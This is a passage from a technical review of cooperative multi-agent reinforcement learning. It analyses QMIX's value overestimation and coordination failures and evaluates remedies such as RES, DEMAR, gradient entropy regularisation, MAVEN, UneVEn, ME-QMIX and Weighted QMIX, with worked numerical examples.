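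The squared slope sets how fast the estimate moves towards its target. It would speed up corrections as much as errors, so it does not by itself explain unlimited growth. Even if every target in an endless task added an error of 2 to the next team value, the inflation b would settle where b = γ(b + 2), which gives b = 198 for γ = 0.99. The estimates can grow without limit only if something else, such as the slopes, grows too.

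### A different fault from a poor stable point

QMIX can choose badly even when its target is not inflated. In the one-step game of Bhustali and colleagues, for example, it chooses a needless second repair, although the target contains no maximum over noisy estimates that could inflate it.

Yang and colleagues note that the monotonicity constraint makes some joint actions look too good and others too bad, whereas overestimation raises all the values above the truth. An equal rise would not change how the agents rank actions, so overestimation does harm when the errors are uneven, or when the targets rise too fast for the network to learn the smaller differences between actions.

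At a poor stable point, the main error is usually an underestimate of the value of a better joint action that the team neglects, such as the joint capture in the hunt. A regulariser that pushes values down is unlikely to correct this error.

According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, even double Q-learning, a standard remedy for overestimation, has non-optimal fixed points, which one later method sought to eliminate.

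### The remedies that failed in a pursuit task

Pan and colleagues showed the problem in a simulated pursuit, where three slow predators had to surround a faster prey that had already learned to escape. QMIX's team value grew without bound and its return collapsed. The mixing weights and slopes grew throughout training, as did the individual values.

Standard QMIX code already includes double Q-learning, which chooses the next action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. This did not prevent the growth in team values. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) had similarly found that adding double Q-learning to QMIX barely changed its estimates or performance in StarCraft.

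Pan and colleagues tried several other remedies in the pursuit task:

| Change to QMIX | Result |
|---|---|
| Clipped double Q-learning on individual values: use the lower of the current and target networks' estimates | Individual values grow more slowly, but slopes and team value keep growing |
| Clipped double Q-learning on the team value | Larger estimates and worse performance than clipping individual values |
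| Penalty on the squared mixing slopes | Slopes stay smaller early on, but individual values grow instead |
| Clipping and slope penalty together | Team value still becomes far too large |
| L2 regularisation: penalty on the squared size of all network parameters | Performance still collapses, even with the best coefficient |

The slope penalty may not prevent inflated team values, because the individual values can grow instead. In a linear mixing network, halving every slope and doubling every individual value leaves the team value unchanged.

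The study gives no such simple explanation for why L2 regularisation failed. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on the size of the parameters and not on the return, so a coefficient small enough to let the network learn correct values may also let it learn inflated ones.

### A penalty tied to the observed return

The method that worked, Regularised Softmax or RES, compares the team value directly with what happened. For each stored step, it computes the discounted return R_t that the team went on to collect in that episode. The loss is

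L = Σ [ (y − Q_tot)² + λ(Q_tot − R_t)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on Q_tot² alone would instead pull every value towards zero, including correct ones. Pan and colleagues also tried a baseline that used several observed rewards followed by the network's own estimate. Since that baseline still contained Q_tot, it grew along with the team value and hardly helped.

Adding the two squared terms has the same effect as changing the target to

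(y + λR_t)/(1 + λ)

and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + λ. The higher learning rate alone did not prevent the collapse. The new target is a weighted average of the usual estimate and an observed return, and even a small weight on the return can matter a great deal. In the endless task above, where each target adds an error of 2 to the next team value, the inflation now settles at 2γ/(1 + λ − γ), provided that the observed returns are accurate on average.

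| λ | Weight on the observed return | Inflation with γ = 0.99 | Task in which the study used this λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 198 | – |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 99 | Covert communication |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 33 | Pursuit of one prey, and of two |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 3.9 | Physical deception |

The choice of λ mattered in practice. In the pursuit task, small values failed to prevent the collapse, and large ones slowed learning.

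Pan and colleagues also tested a clipped penalty, which applies only when Q_tot is higher than R_t. It produced value estimates very close to those of the full penalty, because it was active in 94.4 per cent of cases on average during training.

That share is only an indirect measure of overestimation, because the stored returns come from earlier policies and include random exploratory actions. A correct estimate for the current greedy policy would often exceed them. For the same reason, the penalty can lower the estimated value of a policy that has improved since the agents collected the data.

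The penalty cannot remove the poor stable points of one-step games, because the observed return in those games equals the reward. Both terms of the loss therefore pull Q_tot towards the same number, and the best fit does not change. In longer tasks, the penalty may even keep a passive team passive for longer. Suppose a hunter moves next to a prey, where the best available joint action is worth 10, but the team stays passive and earns nothing. Ignoring the discount, a λ of 0.5 lowers the target for that move from 10 to 6.7. This follows from the formula, but the study did not test RES on the hunt that punishes lone attempts.

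### Softening the maximum

The return penalty stopped the explosion but left some overestimation. RES therefore also replaces the maximum in the target with a softmax average, which weights each joint action u in proportion to exp(β · Q_tot(u)). A large β gives nearly the maximum and β = 0 gives the plain mean.

Averaging over every joint action would be too slow for large teams, and most of the values would be unreliable because the agents rarely try those joint actions. RES therefore uses a subset:

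1. Find the greedy joint action.
2. For each agent in turn, list the joint actions in which only that agent changes its action.
3. Take the softmax average over the greedy joint action and these variations.

Three predators with five actions each have 125 joint actions, of which 13 are in the subset. Training took 4.8 hours with QMIX, 5.2 with RES and 10.7 with a softmax over all joint actions. The subset also performed better than both the full softmax and a random sample of the same size.

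Pan and colleagues prove that the gap between the subset average and the full softmax shrinks exponentially as β grows, but β was only 0.05 in the particle tasks. If the best joint action is worth 10 more than any joint action outside the subset, the bound on the gap for the three predators is still 98.5 per cent of its largest possible value. The theorem therefore guarantees little for these runs, and the case for using the subset rests on the experiments.

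In the hunt with a punishment of 2, a low β could reproduce relative overgeneralisation, even though the softmax is meant to reduce overestimation. The subset around the joint capture contains one joint action worth 10 and ten lone attempts worth −2. With β = 0.05, the softmax average of these payoffs is −0.15. Agents could still learn the value of a capture from its reward, but they would have little reason to move next to a prey. With β = 5, which RES used in StarCraft, the average is almost exactly 10.

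In ablations on the pursuit task, the return penalty was critical for stability, while the softmax made learning more efficient. Performance changed little across a wide range of β. The full method did best in three of the four particle tasks and matched the best methods in the fourth. It also won more often than QMIX on the StarCraft maps, including when neither used double Q-learning.

Pan and colleagues also prove that each part of RES can only lower the bias relative to QMIX. This does not always reduce the bias in magnitude, since it can fall below zero. When they applied the softmax to each agent's individual values instead of the team value, the estimates became too low and performance fell well below that of RES.

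### A later test of RES

Li and colleagues reran RES in StarCraft as a baseline for their own method, QSIM. QSIM averages over the same subset but weights each joint action by how similar the changed action is to the greedy one. It learns similarity from the observations that follow each action. The table shows median win rates in per cent and standard deviations over five runs on the six harder maps.

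| Map | QMIX | RES | QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 84.0 ± 17.8 | 84.0 ± 3.4 | 86.3 ± 2.0 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 90.2 ± 2.6 | 88.1 ± 28.0 | 96.5 ± 1.1 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 69.4 ± 8.4 | 84.4 ± 6.2 | 96.6 ± 2.2 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 76.0 ± 9.9 | 16.5 ± 24.7 | 97.9 ± 1.4 |
| Mixed force (*MMM2*) | 38.3 ± 27.9 | 72.4 ± 33.4 | 75.6 ± 8.4 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 15.0 ± 13.9 | 0.4 ± 32.1 | 57.1 ± 8.8 |

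RES nearly doubled QMIX's win rate on *MMM2* but did far worse with ten Marines. The large standard deviations mean its runs often ended very differently. Some of the inconsistency may come from tuning, since the original study chose λ separately for each map. Even so, the earlier finding of a consistent improvement over QMIX does not extend to this wider set of maps.

QSIM also had smaller estimation errors than QMIX, and even plain averaging over the subset beat QMIX. QSIM's printed formula should divide the sum over the whole team by the number of agents, because the weights add up to 1 for each agent. Without this division, the proof that QSIM's target never exceeds QMIX's does not hold.

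QSIM usually gives the greedy joint action more weight than RES does at β = 0.05. If the other five actions in the hunt have zero similarity to a capture attempt, QSIM with its default setting values the position at 7.6 instead of 10. Li and colleagues also tested QSIM on the Climb Game, where it matched or improved on the original algorithms. A single round of that game has no next step, so QSIM could not change the target there, and any improvement must come from repeated rounds.

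### Regularising what the hypernetworks produce

Yang and colleagues argue that lowering the target is not enough, because large mixing slopes amplify any remaining error. Their method, DEMAR, uses ensembles to lower the target and a regulariser to limit the slopes.

Ensembles are also a standard remedy outside multi-agent learning, and *VaDar* (2026) uses ten value networks by default. DEMAR keeps H versions of the team-value network and K versions of each agent's network. For each update, it draws a random subset of each ensemble and builds the target from the lowest estimates. If the networks' errors were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower of two estimates would be 0.33 too low on average, and the lowest of nine would be 0.8 too low. Larger subsets therefore lower the target more and can cause underestimation.

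The regulariser is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, on the weights and biases that the hypernetworks generate. In the notation of the first section, the loss for one team-value network is

L = Σ (y − Q_tot)² + α_reg · ( Σ|W| + Σ|v| + Σ|b| + |c| ).

The derivation starts from QMIX's mixing formula. The slope of ELU is never above 1, so

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≤ Σ_k |v_k| · |W_ki|.

Shrinking the generated weights lowers the limit on the slopes. If the absolute values in W and v add up to S, no slope can exceed S²/4, so halving S cuts the limit to a quarter. The penalty includes the biases because the network could otherwise raise them to fit an inflated target.

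The derivation also shows that an inflated individual value can push ELU onto a steeper part of its curve, which increases the slope that amplifies the value. This feedback occurs only while ELU's input is negative. Any further growth in the mixing slopes has to come from the weights, which the regulariser limits.

DEMAR's penalty applies only to the mixing weights and biases generated for the states in the current batch, whereas ordinary L2 regularisation applies to the trainable parameters of all the networks. DEMAR's penalty resembles the slope penalty that failed in the pursuit task, and by itself it has the same weakness, because the individual values can still grow.

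The ablations are consistent with this. On a StarCraft map with five Marines against six, preventing overestimation required both the ensembles and the regulariser. On the deception task, severe overestimation remained when the coefficient α_reg was too small, and performance fell when it was too large. The study does not explain the lower performance, but a strong L1 penalty might drive some mixing slopes close to zero, which would leave the affected agents with almost no learning signal.

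The tuned settings had K = 1 in six of the seven main tasks, which switches off the ensemble of individual networks. Only the deception task used both ensembles of the "dual" method, with four individual networks drawn from ten. The team-value ensembles had between 3 and 10 networks, and α_reg ranged from 0.001 to 0.05.

Yang and colleagues tested DEMAR on three particle tasks (five runs each) and four StarCraft maps (six runs each). To provoke overestimation in StarCraft, they added a random number between 0 and 0.02 to every feature of the observations and the state. QMIX failed to learn stably on all seven tasks, and only DEMAR succeeded on all of them. In the deception task, QMIX's slopes were orders of magnitude larger than DEMAR's. They compared methods on StarCraft mainly by episode reward because some methods almost never won.

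The comparison left out the full RES method. The closest competitor it included, S-QMIX, had the softmax target but not the return penalty, which Pan and colleagues had found critical for stability. The results therefore do not show that DEMAR is better than RES. Neither study counted the agents' actions, so we do not know whether any failed QMIX teams had become idle.

### Diverging mixers in offline training

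Mixing networks can also diverge when the agents learn from a fixed dataset. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a monotonic mixer on expert demonstrations from a simulated robot task. The team value grew exponentially, while VDN and separate value networks for each agent stayed stable on the same data.

The method is an actor–critic algorithm, in which a policy network (the actor) chooses actions and a value network (the critic) scores them. The target uses an action sampled from the policy, so it contains no explicit maximum. But training makes the policy favour actions with high estimated values, so errors in the estimates can still raise the targets.

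Lee and colleagues attribute the divergence to the mixing slopes. By their analysis, updates amplify errors when the discount factor times the norm of the slopes exceeds 1. This condition cannot be sufficient for divergence as stated. With two agents, VDN's slopes are both 1 and their norm is √2, so VDN should diverge at any discount factor above 0.71, but it did not diverge in their experiment. The measurements do support the simpler point that the nonlinear mixer, the size of its values and the policy updates become unstable together.

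Their remedy, scale-invariant value normalisation, computes the mean μ of the team values in each batch and their mean absolute deviation σ. It then subtracts μ from both the estimate and the target and divides both by σ. The mean cancels, which leaves

L = Σ (Q_tot − y)² / σ².

Training treats μ and σ as constants when it computes gradients. Within a batch, the new loss has the same minimum as the old one, but the updates get smaller as the values spread out. Normalising only the policy's loss in a similar way slowed the growth, and normalising the critic as well stopped it.

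With this change, the mixer was the best or second-best way of combining values in 17 of 24 configurations. The study covered 16,384 training runs, and each configuration's score came from its best settings. Results also depended heavily on how the policy learned from the values, and were more reliable with a method that stays close to the actions in the data.

Some of this may not carry over to online QMIX. QMIX has no separate policy network, so it has no feedback between actor and critic and no policy loss to normalise. Its optimiser could also weaken the remedy. Pan and colleagues trained QMIX with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so dividing the whole loss by a constant σ² would make almost no difference. Only changes in σ over time would affect the updates.

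The data also differ. An offline learner can assign a high value to a joint action that is missing from its dataset and never correct it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this extrapolation error and explains that it spreads more easily when the action space is large relative to the dataset. An online team can try the action and learn from the result.

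Online training does not entirely remove the problem, because a replay buffer also covers only a small part of the joint action space. *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) identifies extrapolation error as the main cause of wrong targets in methods that learn from stored experience, and finds that it gets worse with more agents.

In the test closest to online QMIX, Lee and colleagues continued training their offline agents for 500,000 steps on newly collected data alone. Agents trained to stay close to the dataset largely kept their performance, while those trained to maximise the estimated value often improved but sometimes got worse. Both groups had a separate policy network and were already trained when the test began, so it does not show whether normalisation would stabilise QMIX when it learns from scratch.

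## Regularisers for credit assignment and exploration

Penalising inflated values does little to help a team that neglects a good joint action. Some researchers attribute QMIX's weaknesses to credit assignment, because the mixing network may not identify which agents contributed to a reward. Others attribute them to exploration, because agents that randomise independently seldom try the right actions together.

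### Credit as a slope

In QMIX, an agent's credit is the slope g_i = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, which scales the error that reaches the agent in training. If the individual values change by small amounts ΔQ_i, the team value changes by about Σ g_i ΔQ_i.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting QMIX*, measure how evenly the mixing network spreads this credit. They turn the slopes into shares and take the entropy of the shares:

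p_i = g_i / Σ_j g_j

H_norm = −(Σ_i p_i ln p_i) / ln n.

Dividing by ln n, the largest possible entropy for n agents, keeps the result between 0 and 1. With slopes of 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their entropy is 1.040, and dividing by ln 3 = 1.099 gives 0.946.

| Slopes of three agents | Shares of credit | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.946 |
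| 4, 1, 1 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.790 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.631 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 |

The measure is not very sensitive near the top of its range, since the entropy is still about 0.95 when one agent has twice the credit of each teammate.

An agent's slope also differs from its contribution. If two agents have equal slopes, but switching actions changes agent 1's value by 10 and agent 2's by 1, agent 1 affects the team value ten times as much. VDN has an entropy of 1 in every state because all its slopes are 1, yet its individual values separated the two players' contributions in the grid game described earlier.

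### How even QMIX's credit is

Zhao and colleagues recorded the entropy throughout training on two grid tasks and eight StarCraft maps, with five random seeds each. They conclude that QMIX gives its agents nearly equal credit. The table compares some of their figures with the entropy that would result if about half the agents had twice the slope of the others.

| Task | Agents | 5th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | About half the agents with double slopes |
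|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 3 | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| Traffic junction | 10 | 0.931 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 10 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 27 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

Credit was at least as uneven as this benchmark in at most 5 per cent of the records on the two Marine maps, more than a quarter with three Stalkers, and about half at the traffic junction, where ten cars have to cross without colliding. The finding therefore holds best for large teams of identical units, where we would expect nearly equal credit anyway.

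As a second test, Zhao and colleagues built QMIX-simple, which forces all the slopes to be equal by adding up the individual values before mixing them:

Q_tot = w_2 · ELU(w_1 · Σ_i Q_i + b_1) + b_2.

The hypernetworks still produce w_1, w_2, b_1 and b_2 from the state, with both weights non-negative. The single-unit network that fitted game 1 in the first section has this form. QMIX-simple matched QMIX on both grid tasks and on the map with 27 Marines. It did better on the mixed-force map *MMM2* but slightly worse with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse result to its smaller hypernetworks.

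### A penalty on even credit

Gradient entropy regularisation, or GRE, adds the entropy to QMIX's loss:

L = Σ [ (y − Q_tot)² + λ · H_norm ].

The new term makes the loss lower when the slopes are less equal. Its gradient updates only the mixing network and its hypernetworks, not the agents' networks. Zhao and colleagues chose λ from 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. Since H_norm lies between 0 and 1, the term can change the loss at one step by at most 0.001, about as much as a temporal-difference error of 0.03 would.

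GRE sped up learning on three StarCraft maps in the main comparison and raised the final win rate on *MMM2* and with 27 Marines. On the grid tasks, final returns were similar with and without GRE, but plain QMIX's return dropped midway through training, while the return with GRE rose gradually. On *MMM2*, GRE brought the entropy clearly below that of plain QMIX, but it stayed fairly high because the temporal-difference loss resists large changes in the slopes.

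The penalty contains no information about which agent deserves credit. Differentiating the entropy shows that a descent step raises each slope whose share of the total is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy before division by ln n, and lowers the others. For slopes of 2, 1 and 1 this threshold is 35 per cent, so the step raises the first slope and lowers the other two. GRE therefore widens any existing differences between the mixing network's slopes, and has no effect when they are exactly equal. The entropy is lowest when one agent has all the credit. The other agents would then have zero slope and learn nothing, which could produce the lazy agents that Sunehag and colleagues saw under central control, though the small λ probably prevents this.

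A mixing network can also lower the penalty without any change in behaviour. For example, if Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + Q_3, doubling agent 1's slope and halving its values reduces the entropy from 1 to 0.946 but leaves every team value and greedy action the same. The speed of learning does change, because agent 1's network now receives twice the error signal.

### Whether even credit causes poor returns

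The results for QMIX-simple weaken the case for GRE. If equal credit held QMIX back on these tasks, forcing credit to be exactly equal should have made it worse. On *MMM2*, forcing the slopes to be equal improved QMIX, and so did a penalty that pushed them apart. At least one of these gains must come from something other than how evenly credit is shared, such as easier optimisation. The study lacks a useful control, which would be to push the slopes apart at random, and does not check whether GRE gave more credit to the agents that had contributed more.

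Equal credit can be correct. *SHAQ* (2021) assigns credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each player adds to a group over all the orders in which the players could join. In its framework, agents that all take their best actions receive equal shares of the team's value, whatever their roles. This result concerns amounts of value, not slopes, so it does not directly justify equal slopes in QMIX, but it does show that unequal credit is not in itself a sign of good learning.

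Suppose instead that an agent is too far from a battle to affect it. With equal slopes, each update raises the value of the action that agent took after a good result and lowers it after a bad one. If its actions are unrelated to the team's payoff, these changes cancel out over many samples, and the averaging formula for VDN gives all its actions the same value. In this case, equal slopes add noise and slow learning, but they do not lead to a wrong answer.

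The coordination failures in earlier sections have a different cause. In the hunt, both agents contribute equally to a joint capture, so they deserve equal credit, and unequal slopes would not make lone attempts succeed.

No experiment with GRE directly addresses a collapse. QMIX already learns all the tasks in the main comparison. Lumberjacks, one of the grid tasks, requires several agents to stand at a tree to fell it, but its rules as described include no penalty for arriving alone.

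### One random choice for the whole team

*MAVEN*, the 2019 study that contains the theorem on uniform sampling, also proposes a way to coordinate exploration. At the start of each episode, a small policy network reads the initial state and draws a latent variable z, which had 16 possible values in the experiments. All the agents receive the same z and keep it until the episode ends. Because z changes their individual action values, each z can produce a different joint behaviour. For any fixed z, the team value is still monotonic in those action values.

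If two passive agents in the hunt each have six actions and explore independently with ε = 0.05, they attempt a capture together on about 0.007 per cent of steps. If they drew z uniformly and only one of its 16 values made both attack, they would attempt a capture together in about 6 per cent of episodes.

All 16 values could produce the same behaviour, however. To prevent this, Mahajan and colleagues add a term that rewards mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about z by watching the episode. They cannot compute it exactly, so they train a classifier q to guess z from the trajectory τ and maximise a lower bound:

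I(τ; z) ≥ H(z) + E[ln q(z | τ)].

With 16 equally likely values, H(z) = ln 16 = 2.77. If all 16 lead to the same behaviour, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its average log-probability is −2.77 and the bound is 0. If each value leads to its own recognisable behaviour, the bound approaches 2.77. In practice, the trajectory contains action probabilities computed from the agents' action values, so that gradients can pass from the classifier to the agents' networks.

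This term makes the behaviours different, but it doesn't make them useful. The return trains only the policy that chooses z, and that policy learns to pick the better behaviours. Ordinary Q-learning trains the agents at the same time. After training, the agents still need one shared signal, z, at the start of each episode.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a small StarCraft map called *micro_corridor*. Drawing z uniformly instead of learning which values to prefer lowered performance, and removing the mutual-information term as well lowered it further. Without that term, learning which values to prefer still did better than drawing z uniformly. Whether the classifier judged single steps or whole trajectories made little difference in most scenarios, and tests with different numbers of z values were inconclusive.

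In a ten-step coordination game, QMIX settled on a return of 10, while MAVEN reached the best possible return of 13. But the exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 steps, or about ten full episodes, which left QMIX very little time to find the better path by chance. A return of 10 out of 13 is also suboptimal rather than degenerate.

MAVEN did much better than QMIX on two of the hardest standard StarCraft maps and about as well on the easier ones. A custom map came closer to testing recovery from a bad policy. Two Marines could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the short one closed after five million steps. MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor, but QMIX did not recover. Its agents might have kept heading for the closed corridor or stopped advancing, and the win rates don't show which.

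### MAVEN on a task with punished attempts

*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) later tested MAVEN on a task that QMIX fails. Eight agents hunted three prey, and a capture needed at least three agents to act at once. A capture earned a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two agents incurred a penalty of p. The study used six random seeds.

| Method | p = 0 | p = 0.004 | p = 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016 |
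|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Solves it | Not among the methods listed as solving it | Fails |
| VDN | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
| MAVEN | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
| UneVEn | Solves it | Solves it | Solves all three |

MAVEN may have had an advantage over QMIX at the lowest punishment, but VDN also succeeded there without a latent variable. At higher punishments MAVEN failed along with the others. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to MAVEN learning varied behaviours without concentrating on the joint actions that the team most needs to try. They also reran the ten-step game for 35,000 steps, about a third of the original training time, and the methods they compared with UneVEn rarely reached the best return.

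UneVEn explores by solving easier versions of the task. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of events, such as captures and failed attempts, and learns policies for many weightings at once. The easier versions punish failed attempts less, so their policies learn to capture sooner. The agents sometimes follow these policies while collecting data, so the policy for the harder version has examples of successful captures to learn from.

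The threshold derived earlier for a two-agent hunt, p/(10 + 2p), shows why this works. It approaches one half as the punishment p grows but never reaches it, so if the partner attempts a capture more than half the time, no punishment can make an attempt look worse than holding back. An exploration method therefore has to make the partner attempt captures often, and varied behaviour may not achieve that.

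UneVEn succeeds at p = 0.016 even though it sums individual values as VDN does. When Gupta and colleagues kept the same value function but let the agents follow only the policy for the original task, training failed at both 0.012 and 0.016, so the success depended on the choice of exploratory actions. Like QMIX's success after a curriculum in *CURO*, this result shows that a restricted team value can support cooperation once the data contain enough examples of it. However, UneVEn can be used only when the events that make up the reward, and their weights, are known in advance.

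Some versions of the hunt are harder than others. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN learned the best joint policy at a punishment of −2 and failed only at −4. In the test by Böhmer and colleagues, however, VDN had a return of 0 at −2. A new method's success therefore counts as curing a collapse only if QMIX has also been run on the same version of the task.

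Even StarCraft can become such a task. Gupta and colleagues note that the benchmark's default reward does not penalise a team for losing its own units. When they weighted damage and deaths on both sides equally, QMIX and VDN failed on many maps, including one with eight Marines on each side that is classed as easy in the benchmark. When the team's own losses counted half as much, both methods still solved nearly all the maps. They do not report whether the units in the failing teams avoided combat.

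### Why an entropy bonus can break the link to the team value

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards agents for acting randomly as well as for earning return. Its optimal joint policy chooses each joint action u with probability proportional to exp(Q_tot(u)/α), where the temperature α sets how random the policy is.

Agents that act independently cannot usually reproduce this ideal policy. Their joint probability is a product of individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of one term per agent, and it can match the ideal policy only if Q_tot is also such a sum. In game 1 of the first section, the payoffs were 0, 1, 1 and 8, so a match would require 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1.

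Earlier methods therefore trained a separate policy network for each agent to approximate the ideal. These networks need not rank actions in the same order as the agents' individual values. IGM can still hold between the individual values and the team value, but the agents act on their policies, and the joint action those policies make most likely may not have the highest team value. *ME-IGM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gap of this kind in a StarCraft task for FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method.

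FOP also shows the problem in the one-step game with a reward of 8 for (A, A) and a penalty of 12. It learned all nine payoffs correctly, but each agent chose A with probability only 0.21, so both chose it about 4 per cent of the time.

### The order-preserving transformation

ME-IGM derives each agent's policy directly from its individual values. It passes the value of every action through the same function,

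f_i(x, s) = W_2 · σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,

where σ is an increasing function such as ELU. As in QMIX's mixing network, hypernetworks generate the weights from the state, and the weights cannot be negative. A higher individual value therefore never gets a lower output. The agent then chooses action u_i with a probability proportional to exp(f_i(Q_i(u_i), s)/α).

Applied to QMIX, the method is called ME-QMIX, and training repeats four steps.

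1. The agents draw their actions from these policies, and the replay buffer stores the results.
2. QMIX's usual loss trains the individual values and the mixing network, but the target uses next actions drawn from the policies instead of the greedy ones.
3. A second loss, (Σ_i f_i(Q_i, s) − Q_tot)², trains the transformations so that their sum comes close to the team value.
4. The temperature adjusts to keep the policies near a chosen level of entropy.

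After training, each agent simply takes its highest-valued action. It needs neither the transformation nor the global state.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much an update can lower the value of the joint policy:

γ/(1 − γ) · E[ C · √(2 · KL) ].

Here C is the largest gap between Σ f_i and Q_tot in the next state, and KL measures how far the update moves the policy. The guarantee of steady improvement is exact only when the gap is zero. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 and a KL of 0.02, the bound permits a loss of 19.8, almost the entire reward available in an episode of the original StarCraft benchmark. In the experiments, the squared gap fell by three orders of magnitude during training. The bound also does not account for errors in Q_tot itself, which the transformation does not correct.

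### What ME-QMIX learned in the risky game

Chen and colleagues trained QMIX and ME-QMIX for 10,000 steps on the same one-step game. QMIX again chose a joint action with a reward of 0, and ME-QMIX chose (A, A), which has a reward of 8. The last column gives the values from VDN's averaging formula when both agents almost always choose A.

| Agents choosing A | Payoff | QMIX | ME-QMIX | VDN formula, partner plays A |
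|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | −8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| One | −12 | −8.5 | −14 to −8 | −12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | −32 to −28 | −32 |

ME-QMIX's table is exactly a sum of individual values, so it succeeded without a more flexible team value. If all joint actions counted equally, its total squared error would be 3,632, against 321 for QMIX. The table fits well only where the agents now act, since their policies choose A with a probability of almost 1. ME-QMIX therefore reached a different stable point.

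The table does not show how training reached this result, since early updates on random actions should push A's value down under either method. The study gives one final table for each method and no success rate over repeated runs. Still, the study uses a game where plain QMIX settles on a safe action that earns nothing.

### Tests on StarCraft and Overcooked

SMACv2 is a harder version of the StarCraft benchmark with randomised teams and starting positions. ME-QMIX had a higher average win rate than QMIX in all 15 scenarios, by 7.2 percentage points on average. But Chen and colleagues took the QMIX figures from another study. They report their own QMIX runs for three scenarios as part of an ablation, and in one of these the difference is 2 points instead of 12. The table gives win rates in per cent for battles of five against five.

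| Team | QMIX, from the other study | QMIX, own runs | Entropy without the transformation | Unrestricted network instead | ME-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 70.2 | 68 ± 4 | 73 ± 5 | 58 ± 3 | 74 ± 4 |
| Terran | 58.4 | 68 ± 5 | 67 ± 4 | 61 ± 4 | 70 ± 5 |
| Zerg | 37.2 | 41 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | 41 ± 4 | 48 ± 5 |

The two ablations test different things. When an unrestricted three-layer network replaced the transformation, the policies could rank actions in the wrong order, and performance fell by 7 to 16 points. This is fair evidence that preserving the order helps, although the two networks also differ in size.

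Removing the transformation does not change the order of the actions, because the policy then depends on exp(Q_i/α), which still favours the highest-valued action. Chen and colleagues attribute this version's lower win rates to misalignment between the policies and the team value, but only the probabilities can be misaligned here, not the ranking. The differences of 1, 3 and 8 points are also small compared with the variation between runs.

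In SMACv2, the transformation had one layer, to keep the number of parameters close to QMIX's. A single linear layer multiplies an agent's values by a positive number and adds a constant, and the constant cancels out in the policy. The layer therefore learns a separate temperature for each agent in each state, which helps explain why removing the transformation made so little difference.

Decaying ε over a longer period did not improve QMIX on the Protoss task, while ME-QMIX performed better. A lower learning rate for the temperature led to more exploration, worse performance early on and higher win rates later.

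The remaining test used Overcooked, a game in which cooks must coordinate in a shared kitchen. In both kitchen layouts, Chen and colleagues found that ME-QMIX learned much faster than QMIX and performed better early in training. They describe QMIX as slower but don't say it failed. QMIX didn't fail on SMACv2 either, where it won between 10 and 70 per cent of battles, so neither benchmark shows that ME-QMIX can fix a team that has collapsed.

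Its success in the one-step game may not carry over to the hunt, because the agents still draw their actions independently. A softmax policy also avoids actions that have looked bad so far, which in the hunt include the capture attempts the team needs. Suppose that two passive hunters value a lone capture attempt at 2 less than each of their five other actions, and that their policies reflect this difference. At α = 1, each attempts a capture 2.6 per cent of the time, and at α = 0.5 only 0.4 per cent, which is less than the 0.8 per cent under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.05. An attempt becomes worthwhile on average only when this rate reaches 14.3 per cent, which would require an α of about 11.

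## What happens when the monotonicity constraint is loosened or removed

Most of the regularisers described so far leave QMIX's mixing network monotonic. Other methods weaken or remove the monotonicity constraint, or add a second value estimate that isn't subject to it. They can represent payoffs that QMIX cannot, but training may still fail to find the right values.

### Weighting the errors

Weighted QMIX learns two team values. The agents act on Q_tot, which is monotonic as in QMIX. A second estimate, Q̂, has its own agent networks and an unrestricted mixer, so it can fit any payoffs. Rashid and colleagues train Q_tot on

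L = Σ w(u) · (Q_tot(τ, u, s) − y)², with y = r + γ Q̂(τ′, u′, s′),

where u′ is the greedy joint action under Q_tot. The weight w(u) is 1 for promising joint actions and a smaller constant α for the rest.

Optimistic weighting treats a joint action as promising if Q_tot underestimates it. Central weighting would ideally give full weight only to the best joint action, but finding it would mean searching all joint actions. The practical version gives full weight to the current greedy joint action and to any with a higher Q̂ value.

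Rashid and colleagues prove that with a small enough α, either ideal weighting gives the best joint action the highest Q_tot and that Q̂ converges to the true optimal values. They assume that every agent sees the full state, that each update covers all states and joint actions, and that training finds the exact minimum. Baisero and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to partial observability.

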